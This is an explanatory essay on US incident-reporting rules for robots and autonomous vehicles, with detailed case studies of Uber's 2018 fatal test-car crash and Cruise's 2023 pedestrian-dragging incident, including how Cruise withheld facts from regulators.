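# How robotics firms respond to publicized failures, and what that predicts for AI labs

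## How a robot failure becomes public and what a firm can do next

When a driverless car, drone or humanoid robot fails in public, the company behind it can fix the fault and try to influence what customers, journalists and regulators believe about it. Most companies do some of each, and outsiders easily mistake one for the other. For example, a company that announces a software update the day after a crash may have fixed the problem or may only have reassured people. Robotics offers about ten years of documented cases, from 2016 to late 2026. These cases are also a limited guide to how companies that build large AI models may behave, now that California and New York have passed laws requiring those companies to report some incidents.

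A robot failure can become public when a bystander films it, an owner complains to a regulator, an injured person sues, an employee talks to a reporter, or the firm files a report that a government agency then publishes. Outsiders sometimes need little evidence to get a regulator's attention. In September 2026 a petitioner asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle defects, to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and gave three links to video footage as evidence. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a file on October 9 covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, with no crash or injury on record. Opening the file committed NHTSA only to deciding whether to grant the petition.

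### The possible responses

A firm whose machine has failed can do any of the following:

- Recall the product. A recall is a formal notice to a regulator that a product has a safety defect, with a promised remedy, meaning the change that the firm says will remove the defect. For software the remedy is often a download, so a recalled car may never visit a garage.
- Send a remote patch, a software or firmware change that travels over a network. It may accompany a recall notice or go out without one.
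- Pause operations, in one city or everywhere. A pause prevents further harm while it lasts but repairs nothing.
- Deny the fault, for instance by insisting that the automated system was switched off.
- Reframe the failure. Here the firm accepts the facts and changes their description, perhaps by stressing another driver's mistake.
- Stay silent, or disclose only what the law compels.

A firm can respond to a single failure in several ways. Suppose a company has 300 driverless delivery vans, and on March 20 one of them rolls backward down a hill and dents a parked car. That evening the company pauses service in the city and reframes the incident by telling reporters that the car stood in a no-parking zone. Three days later it sends a remote patch for the brake software to every van, and in May it files a recall that lists the same patch as the remedy. It stays silent when a local newspaper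 asks whether its vans had rolled before. The patch may well have fixed the fault, but the remark about the no-parking zone is not evidence that it did.

### Recalls and recall queries

US law leaves the first decision about a vehicle defect to the manufacturer. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and its regulations, a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety-related defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify owners and provide a free remedy. The NHTSA filing describes the defect, estimates how many vehicles have it and gives a chronology of the events that led to the decision. If a firm refuses to act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall, which the firm can challenge in court.

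The five days run from when the firm determines that a defect exists, not from the crash. A slow internal inquiry therefore postpones the deadline, but NHTSA can seek penalties if it thinks the firm should have reached that conclusion sooner. The invented van company might face this dispute, because its May notice came far too late if its engineers knew on March 23 that they were fixing a safety defect.

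A firm still has this duty when it repairs the vehicles remotely. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice about crash reporting, explains that separate recall procedures cover safety corrections made through over-the-air updates or at a service center, and that the agency publishes the recall information. A patch without a recall notice usually leaves no such public record, so outsiders may not learn what the firm changed, or that it changed anything.

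In a recall notice, the firm promises that its remedy will work, and NHTSA can check this by opening an investigation called a recall query. It usually does this after a series of new crashes or complaints involving vehicles that have already received the remedy. Investigators ask the firm for data, may test vehicles themselves, and then either close the query or press for another recall. NHTSA does not open a query for every recall, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a remedy worked.

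### The Standing General Order

Firms file recall reports after they have decided on a recall, so NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 to learn of crashes sooner. The order binds only the companies named in it, 106 as of May 2026. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a human driver to keep watching the road.

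Lawyers and regulators call the condition that makes an event legally reportable a reporting trigger. Under the order, several conditions must hold together. There must be a crash on a publicly accessible US road, meaning a physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A vehicle that never touched anything still counts if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's impact. The automated system must have been engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and its end. The company must also have notice of the crash, and a news story or a customer's unproven allegation is notice enough. The severity of the crash then sets the deadline:

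- Five calendar days, if someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed. For automated driving systems, a crash after which any vehicle needed a tow also belongs here.
- The 15th of the following month, for less serious crashes of automated driving systems. The company must report property damage that it expects to exceed $1,000. It must report cheaper damage too if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object.

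The van company would therefore have until April 15 to report the dent. If either vehicle had needed a tow, the deadline would have been March 25. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the order. NHTSA abolished a one-day deadline for certain crashes, introduced the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring monthly filings from companies with nothing to report. A Level 2 crash that results only in a tow no longer has to be reported. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some reporting and did not meaningfully address underreporting by companies.

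The amended order runs for three years from April 24, 2025. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA kept the requirements unchanged, forecast about 9,574 filings a year, and said it was planning a regulation to make the order permanent. It also asked the White House budget office to reinstate the order's paperwork approval, which was last renewed in March 2023 for three years. Federal law excuses people from answering an agency's information request if it lacks a valid approval number.

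The public sees only part of these reports. A company may claim confidentiality for the version of the automation software, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Those three fields would be the most useful for working out what failed. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson identified three more fatal crashes from NHTSA filings and asked how much the public can learn from redacted records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*).

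Companies also write these reports themselves, a weakness that became clear after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Some commenters on the 2026 notice asked for independent verification. NHTSA declined, saying that verification would delay reports that are valuable because they arrive while evidence is fresh. The agency does compare the filings with police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints, and it can investigate further.

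### Near misses

If the van had rolled down the same hill and stopped a foot short of a child, the same fault would have created a greater danger, but the company would not have had to report it under the order because the van hit nothing. Safety specialists call such an event a near miss, meaning a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses usually far outnumber injuries, so they can expose a fault before it hurts anyone. NHTSA declined in 2026 to require companies to report them, citing the burden on industry.

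Some harmful failures fall outside the crash-reporting order. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine, for example, may lead to a death without hitting anything. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies in July 2026 to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of such interference. The agency can act on these events and can open a defect investigation without a crash. But the order does not require companies to report them, so the agency has to learn of them from fire departments, videos and complaints. Under a separate duty, companies must still report a safety defect once they have concluded that one exists.

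### Products, drones and workplaces

Outside the road, the duties differ in who must report as well as in what triggers a report.

The Consumer Product Safety Act applies to products that people use at home, at school or in recreation. A manufacturer, importer or seller must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A firm that is unsure may take up to ten working days to investigate. The firm may have to report even if no one has been hurt, for example after a near miss. The commission must generally keep the report confidential unless the firm agrees to publication or a corrective plan, or the commission takes formal action.

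Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's standard rules for small drones, the pilot in charge must report a flight within ten calendar days if it caused a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The manufacturer has no such duty. If a drone loses power and drops into an empty field, the pilot doesn't have to report it, even if many other drones have the same defect.

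Workplace law requires employers to report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or an inpatient hospital admission within 24. The resulting records can contain little detail. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, is based on a single OSHA document. In February 2019 a worker troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed its interlocked door, and the robotic arm ruptured the worker's intestines. The entry does not identify the employer or the arm's maker, or indicate whether anyone altered the machine afterwards.

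These rules only partly cover humanoid robots. The Standing General Order and vehicle recall law are limited to vehicles made primarily for use on public roads, which excludes walking machines, and drone rules do not apply either. A humanoid for the home is a consumer product, so its maker must report serious hazards to the commission. A humanoid for factories generally is not. The main federal reporting duty there belongs to the factory owner, who may know little about the robot's software, and it arises only when a worker dies or suffers one of the listed injuries. The maker must report to OSHA only when the injured person is its own employee, as in a test laboratory. If an industrial model knocks over a visitor at a trade fair, quite possibly nobody has to tell a federal agency.

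### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It is the main US example of an independent investigation, an inquiry by a body that the firm neither pays nor controls. Its staff can inspect wreckage, subpoena records and interview witnesses. Manufacturers and operators may take part by supplying technical knowledge, but the board writes the findings. The investigation ends with a statement of probable cause and recommendations to companies, regulators and others.

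The National Transportation Safety Board cannot fine a company for an unsafe product or order a recall. Congress left those powers with regulators such as NHTSA, and in 1974 it separated the board from the Department of Transportation so that investigators could criticize the department's own agencies. If the board wrote and enforced the rules, it would have to judge its own work after every accident. Congress also barred the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives firms one less reason to withhold information from investigators. But a company can decline the board's recommendations, even after reading a precise account of its failure.

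### Five questions for every case

Because the duties vary so much, cases are comparable only if one asks the same things of each:

1. What failed? The visible event may have a cause in the sensors, the software, a human operator or the company's procedures, and a firm can repair one while leaving the others alone.
2. Who held the evidence? Sensor logs usually sit on the company's servers. A bystander's video or a police file makes the company's version easier to check.
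3. What did the firm have to report, to whom and by when?
4. What did the firm say, and when did it say it? The order matters. An admission made before a video appears deserves more credit than the same words afterwards.
5. What did the firm change, and what proof is there that the change worked?

The last question is the hardest to answer. A firm's assurance is the weakest evidence, and test results that the firm publishes are somewhat better. A long period of heavy use without the failure recurring is stronger, provided that someone would have noticed a recurrence. The strongest evidence is a check by outsiders with access to the data, such as a recall query or an NTSB inquiry, but few cases receive one.

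### The selection problem

Researchers can study only the failures that became public, which are not a representative sample of all failures. Even the most systematic data, such as NHTSA's crash reports, are skewed. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. Many Level 2 cars are privately owned, and their makers may never learn of a crash. Companies do not have to report mileage or fleet size, so researchers cannot convert the counts into crash rates. A firm that reports more crashes than its rivals may have more dangerous cars, a larger fleet, or better information about its crashes.

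Publicized cases give a biased picture of how firms respond to failures. They leave out firms that found a fault in testing and quietly repaired it, which makes the industry look worse than it is, and firms that successfully hid a fault, which makes it look better. Nobody knows which group is larger. Publicized cases also overrepresent injuries and failures on city streets relative to failures in factories and warehouses, because severe and visible failures are more likely to become public.

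Publicity also pushes firms to act, so the known cases are a poor guide to what the same companies do about a fault that nobody outside has seen. They can show what companies did once people were watching, and whether a particular rule or piece of evidence changed their response.

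## Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death involving an automated test vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which ended a 20-month investigation.

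### The last six seconds

The car was traveling at about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. After that the system relied mainly on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
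| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and holds off braking |
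| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The software failed to detect this because it predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It also wasn't programmed to account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross.

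The braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 g. It then suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The car had already begun to slow for a planned right turn when it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

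The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, tested the standard car on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

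Vasquez could also have prevented the crash. Her phone account streamed a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving, she looked down toward the center console 34 percent of the time. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and braked only after the collision. The board estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Investigators who went to the street at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the dash-camera video, which looks very dark.

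### What the board found at Uber and in Arizona

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The board found that this removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

Uber had reason to know that lone operators might use their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it used the cars' inward-facing cameras to catch 18 of them doing so, then fired nine and retrained the others. Yet supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. She had driven the route 73 times and earned a performance award.

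The unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations managed safety alongside other duties, with no prior experience in that role. Uber trained its operators with motorized dummies that imitated jaywalkers, so the company expected to meet such pedestrians even though its software did not account for them.

Fortune (2018) reported that Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, warned executives about the program five days before Herzberg died. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller asked in his email for better-trained operators and more than one per car, and argued that Uber could cut its test fleet by as much as 85 percent. The warning did not become public until that December.

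Uber filed no application or safety statement with Arizona, because the state required neither for a test car with a person inside. Arizona still had not changed this when the board reported in November 2019, so any other developer could test there on the same terms.

Only one of the board's six recommendations was for Uber. The board asked the company to finish building a safety management system, a formal set of procedures for finding and controlling risks across the organization. It asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles and to evaluate them. It also asked Arizona to require applications for such testing and have experts review them, and the national association of motor vehicle administrators to press other states to do the same.

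### Blaming the operator and the company

The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

The ranking is open to dispute. Vasquez broke a phone rule she knew about, and looking up would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. But the board also cited research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and it called her distraction a typical effect of such work. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, described it as surprising that the board accepted this research and still put the operator first. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came closer to that view when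 he called the failures of both the operator and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem," according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). Sumwalt's reading is more useful for judging repairs, because a more attentive operator might have saved Herzberg, but the software would still have lost track of the next person who crossed there.

Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so it passed the case to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). In a March letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but gave no reasons. She then returned the case to Maricopa County, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

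In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and received three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reported the defense's claim that Vasquez had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone. She had instead told the board's investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted that. Her lawyer also argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone.

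### What Uber did

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its testing there. It reached an undisclosed settlement with Herzberg's family. In May it announced a safety review and hired Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, as an adviser, but declined to discuss the crash while the NTSB was investigating, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Hires Ex-Regulator for Safety Advice; Website Says Software Flaw Caused Accident* (2018). Hart's appointment could help Uber fix its safety problems and also reassure the public, so it is weak evidence of either motive. Later that month Uber permanently closed its Arizona program.

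On November 2, Uber published a safety report and an outside review it had commissioned from Hart and the law firm LeClairRyan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018), the documents set out broad failings in Uber's technology and management. Uber could have presented the crash as the fault of one distracted employee, so its candor deserves some credit, though federal investigators had already revealed the most damaging fact, that the emergency braking was disabled.

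The company had made these changes by the time it resumed testing in December 2018:

- The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it can predict that a pedestrian will cross away from a crosswalk.
- Uber removed the one-second delay, and the car now brakes hard even when it can only reduce the force of a collision.
- Braking can build up four times as fast. At the old rate it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the 7-meter maximum, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained in Tempe.
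- Volvo's emergency braking stays on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands take priority.
- Each car carries two operators. A camera system sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.
- A separate safety department, led by people with long experience in the field, oversees training and operations.

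These changes closely match the faults in Tempe, but there is less evidence that they worked. Uber re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, and the virtual car recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before it would have hit her and braked in time. But this was the company's own test of a single event that its engineers had studied for months. The board accepted that the restored emergency braking reduced the risk, and wrote that the changes to operator oversight and safety management began to address the deficiencies.

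Uber's resumed road tests were also too limited to settle the question. *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018), an Associated Press report, described a few cars driving near the company's offices on weekdays, in daylight and good weather. Eleven months later, the cars were still driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. A clean record under those conditions would be weak evidence that the cars could drive safely on a 45 mph road at night.

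### Why Uber made the repairs

One explanation is that the independent investigation forced Uber to act. Investigators told Uber about safety problems as they found them, so the inquiry could have led to the repairs even though the NTSB published its findings 11 months after the repaired cars returned to the road. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists Noah Zych, Uber's head of system safety, as a member of the fact-finding group, so he would have known first-hand what investigators were asking.

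Still, Uber had the car's logs and could have found the tracking flaw without help. The board credited the organizational changes largely to the outside review Uber had paid for, and the technical changes to internal reviews and continued development.

The rival explanation, which fits the timing, is that Uber needed permission to resume testing. Uber applied to Pennsylvania as it released its safety reports, and promised two employees per car, an emergency braking system that would always be on, and stricter monitoring, according to Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Says Uber Can Resume Self-Driving Car Testing on Public Roads* (2018). The state's approval took effect on December 17, and Uber resumed testing three days later.

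But Pennsylvania did not legally require a permit. The state had published testing guidance in July 2018, after the Tempe crash. CBS News' *Uber To Resume Autonomous Vehicle Testing In Pittsburgh* reported that the guidance was not binding, although officials expected companies to comply. Uber also exceeded the guidance, which allowed a single operator at 25 mph.

So Uber needed political acceptance more than a license. Pittsburgh's mayor was drafting city rules that were in some respects stricter than the state's, and driving there without approval nine months after a death would have been very risky. Uber also had a planned stock-market listing to protect. Carrier Management (2019) reported that executives were trying to resolve a long list of investigations and lawsuits before then.

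Uber's safety work continued after Pennsylvania agreed to let it back on the road, which suggests that returning to the road wasn't its only goal. In May 2019 Uber told investigators that it would need four to five years to complete its safety management system. In August 2020, after criticism from the NTSB, it published a fuller safety report and announced an independent advisory board, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*.

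This is evidence against the simplest version of the permission explanation, but it isn't decisive, because Pennsylvania's approval lasted only a year and Uber would have wanted another. Most likely, Uber's wish to resume testing set the deadline, while the investigation made a superficial repair riskier, because outsiders with access to the data would eventually describe what Uber had and had not fixed. To separate the two pressures, we would need to study a firm that faced a similar investigation but did not want to resume testing.

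Uber sold the unit before finishing the slowest repair. In 2020 it announced the sale to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Some of the work may have continued after the sale. The chapters of Aurora's safety report (2025) follow the same five principles that an Uber safety director presented at a federal workshop in 2019, and they include a safety management system and an advisory board. But the principles were common enough in the industry that Aurora may have reached them on its own.

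## Cruise and the dragged pedestrian in 2023

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a San Francisco company that General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016. Cruise had run a driverless ride service in the city for two years and wanted to expand it.

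The fullest account of the Cruise crash comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm the company hired, whereas federal investigators wrote the main account of Uber's. Cruise hired the firm on October 25, the day after California suspended Cruise's permit. The firm examined about 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but did not interview the regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January, with a heavily redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

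### Why the robotaxi drove on

The woman had started across Fifth Street against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the next one, where the Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The robotaxi was tracking both her and the Nissan, but its planning software did not account for a possible collision between them. She landed in front of the robotaxi 0.78 seconds before it reached her, which Exponent calculated was the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. The robotaxi began to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

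Cruise's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and chose to pull over, a mistake an attentive driver would not have made. After a collision, the software either made an emergency stop or pulled over out of traffic, depending partly on which side of the car was hit. It determined the side from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

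The robotaxi stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again and reached 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, where the maneuver was supposed to end, but its map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them. According to Luu, a technology writer who published detailed notes on the report, the car eventually stopped because one wheel was spinning on her leg at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this as a failed wheel sensor. Otherwise, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

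Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on Cruise's data. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) objected that the consultancy is known for working with defendants, and that Cruise had blacked out details as minor as the number of cameras on the car. But Exponent did blame Cruise's software for the dragging, the finding Cruise had most reason to dislike.

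### What Cruise knew and what it told others

The table follows Quinn Emanuel's account of the night and the next day, in Pacific time.

| Time | Inside Cruise | To outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 9:32 p.m. | The car transmits a 14-second video that ends before the dragging | |
| 12:53 a.m. | | A press statement describes the Nissan's role and leaves out the dragging |
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video of the whole event becomes available, but nobody receives an alert | |
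| 3:45 a.m. | A manager tells colleagues that the car drove on after stopping | |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging | |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders decide not to correct the press statement | Staff keep telling reporters that the car stopped at once |
| 10:05 a.m. | | Briefing for the mayor's office |
| 10:30 a.m. | | Briefing for NHTSA |
| 11:30 a.m. | | Briefing for the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and Highway Patrol |
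| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers show senior leaders a chart of the car's movements | |
| 1:40 p.m. | | NHTSA receives the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | | The one-day report to NHTSA omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | | City transport, police and fire officials watch the full video and ask about the dragging |
| 6:05 p.m. | Managers learn that the crisis team is to disband | |

At first, Cruise had a fair complaint about how the crash was reported. The fire department's news release mentioned a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle but no other car, and early news stories blamed Cruise for the crash. The 14-second video proved those stories wrong. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege." Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, helped draft the press statement and wanted reporters to see only the four seconds of footage in which the Nissan hit the woman.

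Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew of the dragging when the statement went out. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood and partly understood what it meant, but his pictures did not reach the company's database until 2:23 a.m.

Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, sent the first known internal message to a chat channel of 77 employees. He had studied data from the remote-assistance center in Arizona, where staff monitor the cars, and he wrote that the car had driven another one or two car lengths after stopping. A colleague asked whether the woman was under the car while it moved, and Wood replied that he believed so.

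At 6:25 a.m. the chief operating officer told Vogt and five other leaders about the Cruise car's movement. According to Luu, Vogt replied by proposing a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful." His reply focused on the other driver even though he had just learned of a possible fault in his own company's car.

The leaders who met at 6:45 considered correcting the press statement. One participant recalled the view that editing it would hurt Cruise's credibility. An employee summarized the outcome as not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner." For the rest of the day, staff gave reporters a prepared line that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. Outlets including CNBC and ABC News published versions of it. Cruise did not delete the line from its talking points until October 13,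 after one of its lawyers objected.

### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise planned to brief each agency by describing the crash, playing the 45-second video that employees said would "speak for itself," and waiting for questions.

Before the NHTSA briefing, a deputy general counsel called the second movement the "biggest issue," and the team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. Wood then played the video over his home internet connection, which made it freeze and black out. At least two participants remembered that he paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise described the part the regulators had missed, and afterward the team marked its prepared answer "Not discussed."

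The conversation may even have left NHTSA with the opposite impression. Someone said that moving the car would be the worst thing to do while a pedestrian was trapped under it. Participants disagree about whether Wood or a regulator said it first, and the remark probably referred to the rescue. But nobody from Cruise added that the car had already moved with the pedestrian under it.

The DMV could suspend Cruise's permit, and its director had already planned to visit that day to discuss expanding the fleet. That morning, Cruise's head of government affairs emailed the director a summary of the crash that didn't mention the dragging. No one from Cruise told the agency about the dragging in words, and the two sides still disagree about whether the video played at the briefing showed it. The DMV said that the footage ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise participants said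 that Wood had played the full video, though with interruptions, and an examination of his computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought that Wood had probably played or tried to play the full video, and that the DMV had probably not seen the dragging.

Shortly afterward, the same deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved," according to Luu. She described this as a concern, but nobody called the regulators back.

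The 3:30 p.m. briefing for city agencies went differently because the connection worked and the video played properly. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. They replayed the video as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen it, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning." The contrast should have alerted Cruise that its earlier audiences had missed something, but its leaders never met to compare the briefings.

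The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On October 10 it asked Cruise for video from nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV footage from only six, without the low front views that most clearly showed the impact and the pull-over. When the officials objected, Cruise uploaded the 45-second video the same day. At a tense meeting on October 16, a Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to disclose such facts without being asked.

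### What the written reports left out

At the time, NHTSA's crash-reporting order required reports after one, ten and 30 days. The instructions called for a narrative with "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details." A Cruise paralegal, who said he didn't know about the dragging, drafted the first report. It described the Nissan's impact and said that the robotaxi braked aggressively before hitting the woman, but it didn't mention the dragging.

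The paralegal sent his draft to two lawyers and a communications director. One lawyer was the deputy general counsel, who that morning had called the car's movement the biggest issue. The other had attended the NHTSA briefing and noticed that the video cut out before the car moved again. The reviewers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian," among other edits, but did not add that the car had dragged her. Some employees later said they had understood the narrative to cover only the collision itself. Quinn Emanuel rejected that reading because the instructions plainly called for an account of what happened afterward.

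The ten-day report also omitted the dragging. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates, particularly on the woman's condition. One replied that he had none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal told NHTSA that nothing had changed. No lawyer reviewed the filing. Forbes had already reported the dragging on October 6, after a city supervisor described it to a reporter. Cruise had declined to answer the reporter's questions. NHTSA later asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports.

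Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report to NHTSA on November 3. One of its lawyers still thought this was unnecessary because the upcoming recall notice would mention the dragging. GM pressed Cruise to include it, and Cruise's chief legal officer ordered the change.

Cruise mostly withheld facts rather than denying them. An omission can be harder to detect than a denial, which a recording can disprove, because the company may say nothing false and a regulator may not notice the gap unless it already has the missing fact or has specifically asked for it. The Nissan did hit the woman first, and the robotaxi did brake. Cruise's statement about a complete stop also had some basis, since the car stopped for a fraction of a second, but it was badly misleading without the fact that the car then dragged her.

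NHTSA could punish the omission more easily because its written instructions had asked for post-crash details, so a report without them was plainly incomplete. The DMV had no comparable document. Cruise believed the state's narrative crash form applied only to cars on testing permits, and this car was operating under a deployment permit. The DMV therefore depended on what Cruise chose to say in meetings.

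### The recall

At the 12:40 p.m. meeting on October 3, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer refused, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case."

On October 16, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, covering this crash and three other incidents. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on October 24, and by October 27 Cruise had decided to pause driverless service everywhere. On November 2 it filed a recall of 950 automated driving systems. In the notice, Cruise identified the defect as the car pulling over after certain collisions and said the remedy, a software update, would have kept the car stationary on October 2.

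The update targets the right fault, but Cruise's own assurance is the only evidence that it works. Cruise promised to install it before resuming driverless service but never resumed that service, so there is no record of how the updated cars perform on public roads without a driver.

The order of events suggests that the authorities forced the recall, but engineers may have started on the fix before the suspension. Either way, Cruise ran driverless cars for three more weeks after its leaders learned that one had dragged a person.

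### Sanctions, departures and GM's exit

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| October 24, 2023 | California DMV | Immediate suspension of driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 penalty |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and a consent order |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

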